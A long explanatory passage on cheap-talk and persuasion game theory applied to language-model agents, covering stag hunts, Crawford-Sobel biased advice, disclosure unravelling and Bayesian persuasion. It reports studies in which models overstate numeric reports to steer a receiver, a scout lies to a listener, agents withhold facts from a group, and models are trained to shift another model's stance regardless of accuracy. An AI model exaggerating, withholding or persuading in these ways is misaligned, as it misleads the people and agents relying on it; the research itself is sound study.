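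The benefit depended on the channel. In a further test, the researchers placed 50 agents in a network and let each send only one word, shared with all its neighbours. In randomly connected networks, two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, were less stable with these messages than with none, while Falcon was more stable. The researchers suggest that a single word without context may add noise, and that silence may then be preferable.

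The later study, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), ran 19,200 pairings across four games, including a stag hunt and a version of chicken called snowdrift. The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Agents became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five, all of which used framings about social life or teams.

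In this study's stag hunt, messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents hunted stag from 56% to 83%, and the average payoff from 3.38 to 4.37 out of a possible 5. Nearly all of that gain came from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched action every round across the four games, even in a game where one action was always better. In the stag hunt, messages raised Qwen's average payoff from 2.61 to 4.57 and Granite's from 2.40 to 4.22. Falcon, which did not show this switching pattern, went from 4.12 to 4.14, a difference that could easily be chance.

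It isn't clear how much of this stabilising effect comes from communication. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's message with irrelevant sentences about the colour of the sky and the number of sides on a square. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by about 13 percentage points compared with no message, and the irrelevant text lowered it by about 7. For Falcon, the real message and the irrelevant text had much the same effect. But when the irrelevant text appeared as a message from the partner, Qwen switched more than it did with no message. So some of the effect comes from what the partner says, and some from having any extra text in the prompt.

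The snowdrift results are also hard to reconcile with the theory of chicken. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents yielded from 48% to 75%. Mutual yielding isn't an equilibrium of a single round, because either agent could have earned 5 instead of 3 by going. Repeated play can sustain it, since a partner may retaliate, but the models may also favour the cooperative-sounding action after exchanging friendly messages.

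The stag hunt in this study is also an easier case than Aumann's. A hare hunter prefers its partner to hunt stag, so it has a motive to mislead. But hunting stag is worthwhile once the chance that the partner will do so reaches 1/3, far below the 7/8 required in Aumann's game. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) and *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) use a four-player hunt in which a hare always yields 3 and a stag yields 10 if everyone joins, so an agent that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by misleading the others. A stronger test would give language models Aumann's own payoffs and vary whether they choose their action before or after they speak.

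### When the reports are corrupted

Agents may also have to rely on announcements from malfunctioning partners. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of up to five copies of a model play a stag hunt in which a minimum number had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The agents publicly reported their choices in turn, and each could see the earlier reports. For some agents, the simulator secretly reversed the choice and had the model write a new justification to match.

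The main measure was whether enough agents chose stag. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the success rate fell from 97% with one corrupted agent to 12% with four. Most of this fall occurred because the simulator reversed the corrupted agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and four choices are reversed, only one stag hunter remains. Based on the models' choices before the reversal, 78% of rounds with four corrupted agents would still have succeeded, so the models' own willingness to hunt stag fell much less than the success rate did.

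The simulator reversed both the corrupted agents' actions and their public reports, so the reports accurately described what those agents did. The experiment therefore tests the effect of unreliable partners more than the effect of false announcements. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of misleading messages would require corrupting the reports but not the actions.

The payoffs suggest that the uncorrupted agents were too slow to give up on the stag. When 80% of agents were corrupted, the uncorrupted ones earned an average of 1.44 per turn, although choosing hare would have guaranteed them 2. They did respond to reports, and were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the reports were stag reports than when none were. This is a correlation, though, and other features of the game's history may explain part of it.

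### Matching without a message

Agents built on the same model might not need announcements, since each could expect the other to think as it does. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 language models and 301 people. Participants answered 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour, without communicating. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another participant, and some had to differ from one. The study measured the agreement rate, which is the probability that two participants give the same answer. In the matching game, this is also the average payoff if a match counts as 1.

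Models playing against copies of themselves gave the same answer 58% of the time when they had no reason to match and 72% when they did. The rates for people were 14% and 31%. Much of the models' success therefore came from their existing tendency to answer alike, but they also adjusted their answers to the task. Models picked 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 79% of the time when they had to match. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies, but their rate of 53% was still well above the rate for people.

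In the main experiment, the prompt described the other player only as "another LLM". A second version told the model that it was playing an identical copy of itself. On average, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the models had to match and fell by 2.0 when they had to differ, but neither change was statistically significant. Models without step-by-step reasoning did benefit significantly in the task that required different answers. The models mentioned copies more often in their written reasoning, which shows that they took in the information, but it rarely changed the outcome.

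Similarity makes coordination harder when agents need to do different things, such as search different areas or merge into different gaps. People who had to give different answers clashed 4% of the time, while models facing copies of themselves clashed 27% of the time. One model, Gemma 3 27B, clashed 93% of the time. Most models could list plenty of valid answers, and choosing at random from such a list cut the clash rate between copies to 12%. An announcement should reduce clashes further. If one agent says "Lima", the other can name any other city, and the first has no reason to mislead it.

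## How much can an agent credibly say when interests partly conflict?

An adviser and the agent it advises often want nearly the same thing. Suppose a supplier's forecasting agent knows how much a shop will sell next week, and the shop's purchasing agent has to place the order. Both want the order to be close to actual sales, but the supplier prefers a somewhat larger order than the shop does. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that an adviser in this position can credibly reveal roughly what it knows but not exactly, and that it can reveal less as the conflict of interest grows.

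*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simplest version of the model. The *state* ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the shop example, it is next week's sales as a share of shelf space. The sender knows ω and sends a cheap-talk message. The receiver then chooses an action *a*, the size of the order. The receiver's loss is (*a* − ω)², and the sender's is (*a* − ω − *b*)². The *bias* *b* is how much higher the sender wants the action to be than the receiver does, and both agents know it. Because the errors are squared, an action 0.2 away from an agent's ideal gives that agent four times the loss of an action 0.1 away.

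### Why exact honesty breaks down

Suppose the sender's bias is 0.12 and the receiver believes every report and orders that amount. When sales will be 0.40, the sender wants an order of 0.52, so it reports 0.52. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.12 from every report, the sender does best to report 0.64. The same problem arises in any language that has a separate message for each state, because a sender at 0.40 gains by using the message for 0.52. A sceptical receiver can work this out, so exact honesty is not an equilibrium.

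Vaguer messages can remain credible because misreporting changes the receiver's order by a large amount. Suppose the sender can only say "low", for sales below 0.5, or "high". A receiver who believes the message orders the middle of the range, which is 0.25 or 0.75. A sender at 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.25, so it truthfully says "low". But a sender at 0.40 wants 0.52, which is closer to 0.75, so it falsely says "high". Every sender above 0.38 says "high" because it wants an order above 0.5, which is midway between the two orders.

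A receiver who expects this takes "high" to mean anything from 0.38 to 1 and orders 0.69, and takes "low" to mean anything below 0.38 and orders 0.19. The halfway point between the orders is now 0.44, so senders above 0.32 say "high". Repeating the reasoning moves the boundary to 0.29, then 0.275, and eventually to 0.26, where the orders are 0.13 and 0.63. A sender at exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. This is an equilibrium because senders below 0.26 prefer to say "low", senders above it prefer to say "high", and the receiver's orders are the best it can do with that information.

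### How many intervals can the sender use?

The sender on the boundary also gives the general rule. Suppose two neighbouring intervals meet at *t*, and the lower one has length *L* and the upper one length *U*. The receiver responds with the midpoints, *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *U*/2. A sender at *t* wants *t* + *b*, and it has to be indifferent between the two responses. If it preferred one of them, so would senders just across the boundary, and some of them would name the wrong interval. The two distances must therefore be equal:

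(*t* + *b*) − (*t* − *L*/2) = (*t* + *U*/2) − (*t* + *b*)

This simplifies to *b* + *L*/2 = *U*/2 − *b*, or *U* = *L* + 4*b*. Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so the messages are fairly precise about low sales and become vaguer as sales rise. This happens because the sender is tempted only to overstate sales, so the upper interval has to be wide enough that its midpoint overshoots what senders just below it want.

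If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length ℓ, their lengths must add up to 1:

*N*ℓ + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) = *N*ℓ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1

Since ℓ must be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. The largest *N* that satisfies this is

*N* = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For *b* = 0.12 the expression inside them is about 1.6, so the sender can use two intervals. For *b* = 0.01 it can use seven. Once *b* reaches 0.25 there is only one interval, and the sender can convey nothing at all.

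Any smaller number of intervals also gives an equilibrium, so an uninformative one, called the *babbling* equilibrium, exists however small the bias. If the receiver always orders 0.5, the sender might as well send random messages, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. When several agents learn by trial and error, babbling takes the form of a channel that they ignore, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out. In the merging-car example, words alone convey nothing, because hurried and patient cars both want the highway car to yield. The supplier can convey something because it wants a smaller order when sales will be low than when they will be high.

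### What the lack of trust costs

The table gives average losses when *b* = 0.12.

| What the receiver learns | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| Whether sales are above 0.26 (best equilibrium) | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Exact sales | 0 | 0.0144 |

In each row, the sender's loss exceeds the receiver's by *b*², or 0.0144. The receiver's errors hurt both agents equally because they average out to zero and so don't shift the order towards what the sender wants.

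Before it learns the state, the sender would therefore choose to be exactly honest if the receiver would believe it, because its loss would fall from 0.050 to 0.0144. Once it knows the state, it would rather exaggerate, and because the receiver expects this, both end up worse off. About 70% of the sender's loss in the best equilibrium comes from the receiver's uncertainty, and the other 30% comes from the conflict of interest itself. *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin and Başar, 2019) explains that a sender who could commit to a disclosure rule in advance would do at least as well as in any equilibrium.

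Sayin and Başar also review extensions of the model in which the receiver learns more from talk. When the information has several dimensions and several senders have different biases, the receiver can sometimes learn everything, even if the biases are very large. With a single sender, it may learn the exact values of some dimensions but only the intervals in which others lie. A shop might therefore learn more from two suppliers with different biases than from one.

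### What language models tell the receiver

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the model to test language models. They gave each language model the state to six decimal places, the bias and both payoff rules, and asked for one short message to the receiver. Some prompts were neutral, some told the language model to maximise its own payoff, and some told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The study collected 39,569 messages from eight language models. Four, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered without extended reasoning. The other four, which the researchers added after registering their plan, were reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

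The researchers used a statistical decoder, rather than an agent, as the receiver. They fitted it to the messages and the true states to estimate the average state behind each message. They then measured the share of uncertainty about the state that the messages removed, where 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

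| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as they would in the most informative equilibrium. They did so by giving a precise number that was too high. With no bias, every model reported the exact state. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty.

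A message can be informative without being true, although the study's title suggests truthfulness. If sales will be 0.40 and the model reports 0.52, anyone who knows how much it overstates can recover the true figure, but 0.52 is still wrong as a forecast. However, most of these messages were bare numbers, so a model may have meant "order 0.52", which would not be a false statement, rather than "sales will be 0.52".

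#### Hints about the equilibrium

The researchers then told the models that the equilibrium divides the states into intervals, and how many there are. With this hint, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never named one. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 84% to 99%.

The models may have worked out the boundaries or remembered them, since the formula is standard and probably in their training data. As a check, the researchers gave a hint with two intervals too many, which no equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 had named a correct interval in 65% to 80% of its messages after the true hint, but after the false one it mostly sent labels such as "Interval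 9". With the true hint, it may have been computing the equilibrium or just producing a division with the number of intervals it was given.

Following the correct hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. This makes sense because the decoder adjusts to whatever the sender does. When a sender adds 0.12 to every report, the decoder subtracts it, and the sender's loss is only 0.0144. If the sender instead uses the two equilibrium intervals, the decoder can recover only the interval, and the sender's loss is 0.050. The models therefore had nothing to gain from being vague, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show how the models would behave if vagueness benefited them.

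#### An error in the decoder

The original decoder led to the opposite conclusion about the reasoning models. It took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked when the messages were bare numbers. After the hints, though, it took 7 from "Interval 7" and 0.51 from "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and put both on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the decoder scored it as using two intervals, with information of 0.17.

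The corrected decoder handles intervals, labels and plain values separately, and finds six intervals and information of 0.54 for GPT-5.5. The researchers also checked whether each message named a correct interval. This check needs no fitted decoder and is the stronger evidence for the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The original decoder was preregistered and internally consistent, so its output alone would not have revealed the mistake.

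### Who pays for exaggeration?

The benchmark's decoder was effectively a sceptical receiver that knew the sender's habit. With a bias of 0.12, such a receiver subtracts 0.12 from the report and loses nothing, while the sender loses 0.0144. If the receiver is naive and orders the reported amount, it loses 0.0144 and the sender loses nothing. (This ignores the few states near the top, where the report would exceed 1.) In both cases the loss falls on the agent that doesn't get its preferred amount, and its size depends only on the bias.

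With a bias of 0.12, the naive receiver still does better than the sceptical receiver, who loses 0.035 in the best equilibrium. A sender who wants the action to be higher by *b* gains nothing by exaggerating further to a receiver who believes it, so the naive receiver loses at most *b*². The sceptical receiver's loss in an equilibrium with *N* intervals is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, which is greater than *b*² whenever *N* is at least 2. When the bias is small, the vague messages that result from suspicion therefore hurt the receiver more than exaggeration does.

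That limit disappears if the sender wants the largest possible order. The sender then always reports 1, and a receiver that believes the report loses 0.333 on average, four times what it would lose by ignoring it. The patient car in the merging example is closer to this case, since it wants the highway car to yield whatever the truth is.

An honest sender may also do worse because other senders exaggerate. Suppose it truthfully reports 0.40 and the receiver, used to inflated reports, orders 0.28. The receiver loses 0.0144. The sender wanted 0.52, so the order is 0.24 too low and the sender loses 0.0576, more than in the two-interval equilibrium. A model that stopped inflating its numbers would do badly with receivers that kept correcting for inflation, unless they could tell that it had changed.

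### People exaggerate too

People in laboratory versions of this game behave rather like the language models. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders conveyed less information as preferences diverged, but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers also relied on the messages more than they would in that equilibrium. Both sides' average payoffs were still close to the equilibrium prediction.

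According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments give little or no support to the prediction that people divide the states into intervals. Senders seem instead to report the true value plus some amount. Receivers can therefore infer more than the theory predicts, but this is not an equilibrium, because once receivers corrected for the exaggeration, a sender would gain by exaggerating more. The models may have picked up this habit from human text, or they may have used the payoff rule to find the action that gave them the highest payoff and reported that, and the benchmark can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

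### Algorithms that learn to talk

The language models had no chance to learn from the receiver's responses. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) studied a sender and receiver that both learn. The agents started with arbitrary estimates of each choice's reward, tried different choices, and updated the estimates after each round. The state took one of six values, 0.2 apart, and each pair played up to ten million rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs at each of 101 levels of bias.

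Almost all the pairs settled at or very close to an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one, and tended to settle on the less informative one when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. Below 0.1, exact honesty is an equilibrium in this version, because the smallest possible lie moves the receiver's belief by 0.2, which overshoots what the sender wants. Even so, senders revealed everything only when the bias was close to zero.

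Condorelli and Furlan say that human senders slightly under-communicate and that their algorithms are a good match, but Cai and Wang, whom they cite for the human behaviour, report over-communication. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the sender, while the sender did better. They have no convincing explanation, but think the cause may be that the receiver sometimes had several equally good responses to a message.

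Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) reached a different result in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, where the sender learns and the receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds optimally. They proved that when the bias is large enough to matter, no Crawford-Sobel equilibrium is stable, so the sender's language keeps changing.

In the simulations, the sender used the same message for all the highest states. Below those, almost every state had its own message at any given moment, but the pairings kept changing. A sender in one state would learn that the message for a slightly higher state brought a better response and start using it. The receiver then took that message to mean a lower state than before, so the sender in the higher state switched to another message. Eventually the sender stopped using the message for the lowest state except in random experiments. The receiver therefore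 responded to it with an action near the average, senders in middling states started using it, and the cycle continued.

The receiver always knew the current code, so it learned more from this unstable language than it would have in the best equilibrium. Both agents also earned more. The decoder in the language-model benchmark also adapts to the sender. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who lagged behind the sender would learn less, and that communication might collapse into babbling. The two studies differ in whether the receiver has to learn and in whether the sender ever stops experimenting. Either difference could explain why only one of them found stable equilibria.

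### When interests agree

If the bias is zero, the sender has no reason to exaggerate, and exact honesty is an equilibrium that gives both agents their best possible result. Babbling is still an equilibrium, but learning agents can escape it. When Calvano and colleagues started their sender with an uninformative policy, any small tendency to use one message more often in one state improved the receiver's response, which reinforced the tendency. In every run with 21 states, the agents gained at least 98% of what full honesty would have given them.

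None of those runs reached full honesty, even when the sender started there, because the sender experimented. Since some messages are then random, the receiver moves its response towards the average. The sender learns to exaggerate in extreme states to offset this, so it starts sending the same messages in different ones. Reducing the experimentation very slowly almost always led to full honesty. But when interests conflicted, the same slow schedule left the sender worse off, so a designer who isn't sure whether the agents' interests agree faces a trade-off.

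Groups have a further problem, because each member may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose four agents choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of Ana, and each also knows one fact in favour of Ben that the others don't. Each agent sees three facts for Ana and one for Ben, but together they have three for Ana and four for Ben. If the facts carry equal weight, the group should choose Ben. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. None of the agents has a reason to mislead the others, but each may think its own fact isn't worth mentioning.

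Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of this kind in which groups of four Claude models discussed choices such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached a majority for the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

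Anthropic compares this with human groups, in which members either never mention the facts that only they know or stop pressing them once a consensus forms. Those two failures can sustain each other, much as in the babbling equilibrium. An agent gains nothing by pressing its fact if the others will stick to the consensus anyway, and the others have little reason to reconsider if nobody presses new facts. The reported scores don't show which failure was more common. Withholding is plausible, since Yadav and colleagues found that copies of o3 with a shared goal often failed to send information even when asked for it, and in a hidden profile the others don't know what to ask for.

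Telling agents to trust each other more would probably help these groups but could hurt elsewhere. In another Anthropic test, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. Mythos 5's choices stayed about 85% accurate even at higher lying rates, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The listener could identify the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie eventually contradicted an honest report. In a hidden profile, only one agent holds each decisive fact, so the others can't check that agent's report against another.

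## What changes when an agent can prove its claims or bind itself in advance?

The supplier in the previous section could convey only a rough forecast, because the shop could not check a precise one. A sender can be more convincing if it has evidence it can withhold but not forge, or if, before learning anything, it can bind itself to a rule about what it will reveal.

Suppose an agent sells a used machine of quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and a buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. The seller knows the quality and has a certificate that proves it. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay the average, 2.5. A seller with a 4 would rather show its certificate and get 4. Once buyers expect this, they assume a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3 and pay it only 2. A seller with a 3 then shows its certificate too, which lowers the price a silent seller gets to 1.5,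 so a seller with a 2 does the same. The buyer therefore expects any seller that stays silent to have a 1, and pays it 1.

Economists call this *unravelling*, and Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, trace it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. The argument doesn't require four levels. Whenever sellers of different qualities stay silent, the buyer pays for their average quality, which is less than the best of them could get by disclosing. That seller therefore discloses, and the same reasoning then applies to those who are still silent.

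A merging car that can prove it is hurried will do so, because the highway car then yields and the merging car gets 2 instead of −9. If the merging car offers no proof, the highway car can therefore infer that it is patient and hold, which raises the highway car's average payoff from 1.8 to 2.8.

Unravelling happens only if the receiver is sceptical. If a naive buyer keeps paying 2.5 when sellers stay silent, sellers with a 1 or a 2 have a reason to hide their certificates, and the buyer overpays them by 1.5 and 0.5 respectively. With a sceptical buyer, sellers still average 2.5, but those with good machines get more than that and those with bad ones get less.

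### Why agents with proof stay silent

Disclosure may be costly. If showing the certificate costs 1.1, a seller with a 2 would be left with 0.9 after disclosing, less than the 1 that even the most suspicious buyer pays a silent seller. In one equilibrium, only sellers with a 3 or a 4 disclose, and buyers pay silent sellers 1.5.

The buyer may also doubt that the evidence exists. Suppose half the sellers at each quality level have no certificate. With two sellers at each of the four levels, the four without certificates have to stay silent. Of the four with certificates, those with a 3 or a 4 disclose and those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. The six silent sellers' machines have an average quality of 13/6, or about 2.17, so a seller who could prove a 2 does better by hiding it. Sellers with a 3 or a 4 but no certificate lose, because the buyer judges their machines by the same average. An AI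 agent that never kept a log would be in the same position if others couldn't tell it from an agent that had deleted one.

Other senders stay silent because the receiver would exploit what it learned. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer that can prove how much it values a product before the seller sets a price. If the buyer proves its exact value, the seller charges that amount and the buyer gains nothing from the purchase.

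A buyer in this position can still gain by revealing roughly what its value is. Suppose the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the seller has no costs. If the buyer reveals nothing, the seller charges 0.5 and makes 0.25 on average, and the buyer's average gain is 0.125. Now suppose the buyer proves only whether its value lies in the range 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.125 to 0.25, and so on. The seller's best price is the bottom of the range, so every buyer buys. The seller's average profit rises to 0.333 and the buyer's average gain to 0.167. This is an equilibrium if the seller responds to any other message by assuming the highest value the message allows. Full disclosure would give the seller 0.5 on average and the buyer nothing.

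### Committing to a disclosure rule

In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender publicly commits, before it learns the state, to a rule that sets the probability of each signal in each state. The receiver knows the rule, sees the signal, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so without further information the judge always acquits. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that recommends convicting every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The probability of guilt after a recommendation to convict is therefore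 exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts because the model assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. The other 40 defendants are all innocent, and the judge acquits them.

| Disclosure rule | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Prosecutor's best rule | 60% | 70% |
| Reveal everything | 30% | 100% |

The judge interprets every signal correctly and still convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, including all 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as under full disclosure, while the judge makes no more correct decisions than with no information. The prosecutor's rule works only because it is binding. A prosecutor who could choose the recommendation after seeing the evidence would always recommend conviction, and the judge would ignore it.

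A car manufacturer could do the same with the lights of its merging cars. If it programs every hurried car and five in nine of the patient ones to flash, a flashing car is hurried with probability 1/6, which is just enough for the highway car to yield. The merging cars then average 1.6, and the highway car averages 1.8, the same as it would get with no lights. If only the hurried cars flashed, the merging cars would average 1.1 and the highway car 2.8.

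#### From the example to the concave envelope

A graph of the prosecutor's payoff *v*(*μ*) against the judge's belief *μ* also shows the prosecutor's best rule. The payoff is 0 when *μ* is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A disclosure rule splits the prior into several posteriors, and Bayes' rule requires only that their average, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior. The prosecutor's best rule produces a posterior of 0 for 40% of defendants and 0.5 for the other 60%, which average to the prior of 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

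If a rule leads to two posteriors, draw a straight line between the corresponding points on the graph. The sender's average payoff is the height of that line at the prior. Full disclosure gives the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which has a height of 0.3 at the prior. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) reaches 0.6, and no other line between points on the graph is higher there. In general, the sender solves

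*V*(*μ*₀) = max Σ *wᵢ* *v*(*μᵢ*), subject to Σ *wᵢ* *μᵢ* = *μ*₀

where *μ*₀ is the prior and *wᵢ* is the probability of the posterior *μᵢ*. The solutions for all possible priors form the *concave envelope* of *v*, which is the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. For the prosecutor, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. (The same construction appears in repeated games, where an informed agent controls how fast its actions give it away.)

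Disclosure helps the sender only where the envelope lies above the original graph. If the prior were 0.6, the judge would convict anyway, and the prosecutor would do best to reveal nothing. The forecasting supplier's best rule, by contrast, is full disclosure, which would also benefit the shop. The power to commit can therefore benefit both agents or only the sender, depending on how the sender's payoff varies with the receiver's belief.

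#### When evidence does the work of commitment

A sender with evidence can sometimes do as well as one that can commit. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer takes a bundle of the product and an add-on only if it expects a quality of at least 0.75. Suppose the seller profits only from the bundle. If it always proved the exact quality, it would sell the bundle a quarter of the time. If it proves only that quality is above 0.5 whenever this is true, the buyer expects 0.75 and buys, so the seller makes the sale half the time, which is the most it could achieve with commitment. Unravelling doesn't start, because a seller with a quality of 0.9 already makes the best sale available and gains nothing by distinguishing itself from one with 0.6.

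Outcomes with and without commitment can differ when the buyer has more options. Suppose the seller can also earn 0.6 by selling the product alone, which the buyer wants if it expects a quality of at least 0.5. Under the best rule the seller can commit to, it sells some products with quality above 0.75 alone. Without commitment, a seller with one of these products would prove its quality and sell the bundle instead. From the partitions in the example, I calculate an average profit of 0.6125 with commitment and 0.609 without, so commitment adds very little here.

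Ali and colleagues prove a broader equivalence under three assumptions. First, the sender never gains by fully revealing its type. Second, for every message, the receiver can suspect a worst-case type that no sender able to send that message would want to be mistaken for. Third, the prior and the receiver's payoffs are continuous. Under these assumptions, any pair of payoffs that a committed disclosure rule could produce also arises, at least approximately, in some equilibrium of voluntary disclosure. Some of these outcomes are bad. In their insurance example, customers who can disclose medical evidence may end up better or worse off than if nobody could disclose any, depending on which equilibrium they and the insurer reach.

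### Language models as strategic persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based a test of persuasive ability on Bayesian persuasion. They had one language model, the sender, try to move another, the receiver, towards endorsing each of 475 claims from debate and opinion datasets. The receiver gave its stance on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The sender's score was the change in that stance after one message or after three rounds.

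With Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points from one message and 1.27 from three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by rewarding it for moving the receiver. Training raised its gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38, and it also improved against two receivers it hadn't trained with. All these models are old now, so the absolute scores matter less than the increases from more rounds and from training.

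The test measures something looser than what the theory describes, though. The prompts and messages don't give the receiver a committed disclosure rule, so the receiver, unlike the judge in the prosecutor's example, can't work out how often the sender would have sent the same message if the claim were false. The training reward also depended only on the receiver's final stance, not on accuracy.

The results make me doubt that the receivers behaved as the theory assumes. A Bayesian receiver that knows the sender's rule can't expect its own belief to rise on average, although its actions may change, as the judge's do. DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points with a single message, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. The sender was the same and the receivers are similar in size, so a difference that large seems more likely to come from Mistral being easily swayed than from a clever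 choice of what to reveal. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models aren't perfectly rational receivers. They had 45 people check 149 transcripts and found that Llama's changes of belief were mostly reasonable, but they didn't check Mistral's.

#### Adding wording to the model

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a step in which the sender chooses a *framing*, such as a slogan, before learning the state. The framing changes the receiver's prior in a way that needn't follow Bayes' rule. The sender then commits to a disclosure rule as before.

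Their version of the prosecutor's example shows that a small change in the judge's prior can have a large effect. A fixed disclosure rule recommends conviction for all guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's text swaps the guilty and the innocent, but its numbers fit only this version.) If the judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.33, a recommendation raises it to just under 0.5, and the judge never convicts. If framing raises the prior to 1/3, the judge follows every recommendation and convicts about two-thirds of defendants.

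Framing can also leave the judge worse off than having no information. A receiver with the right prior avoids this on average, because it can ignore the signals. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty, as before, but the prosecutor's wording makes the judge start from a belief that 40% are guilty. The prosecutor can now recommend conviction for two-thirds of the innocent defendants. The judge convicts 77% of all defendants and reaches the correct verdict in only 53% of cases, compared with 70% if the judge had ignored the prosecutor.

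Dütting and colleagues prove that finding the best framing for a fixed disclosure rule is computationally hard, and that the sender's payoff can jump after a tiny change in the receiver's prior. Choosing the framing and the rule together is easier, since the best payoff then changes smoothly with the prior. They tried this joint approach on an invented clothing brand, with a slogan and product description as the framing and discounts as the signals. One language model wrote the text, another estimated what customers would believe from it, and a standard optimiser found the best discount rule for those beliefs.

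To check the estimates, the researchers asked 55 people to compare pairs of product descriptions after reading an existing brand's text. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the beliefs inferred from these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4's estimates ranked the possibilities in the same order. Both models then wrote texts that scored higher than the original, and Claude's scored highest. But those scores came from GPT-5.2's estimates of customers' beliefs, so they don't show that the new texts would persuade people.

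### Revealing information only to an agent that can't exploit it

A buyer might disclose how much it values a good if the seller first bound itself not to use that information to raise the price. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make disclosure depend on each other's commitments.

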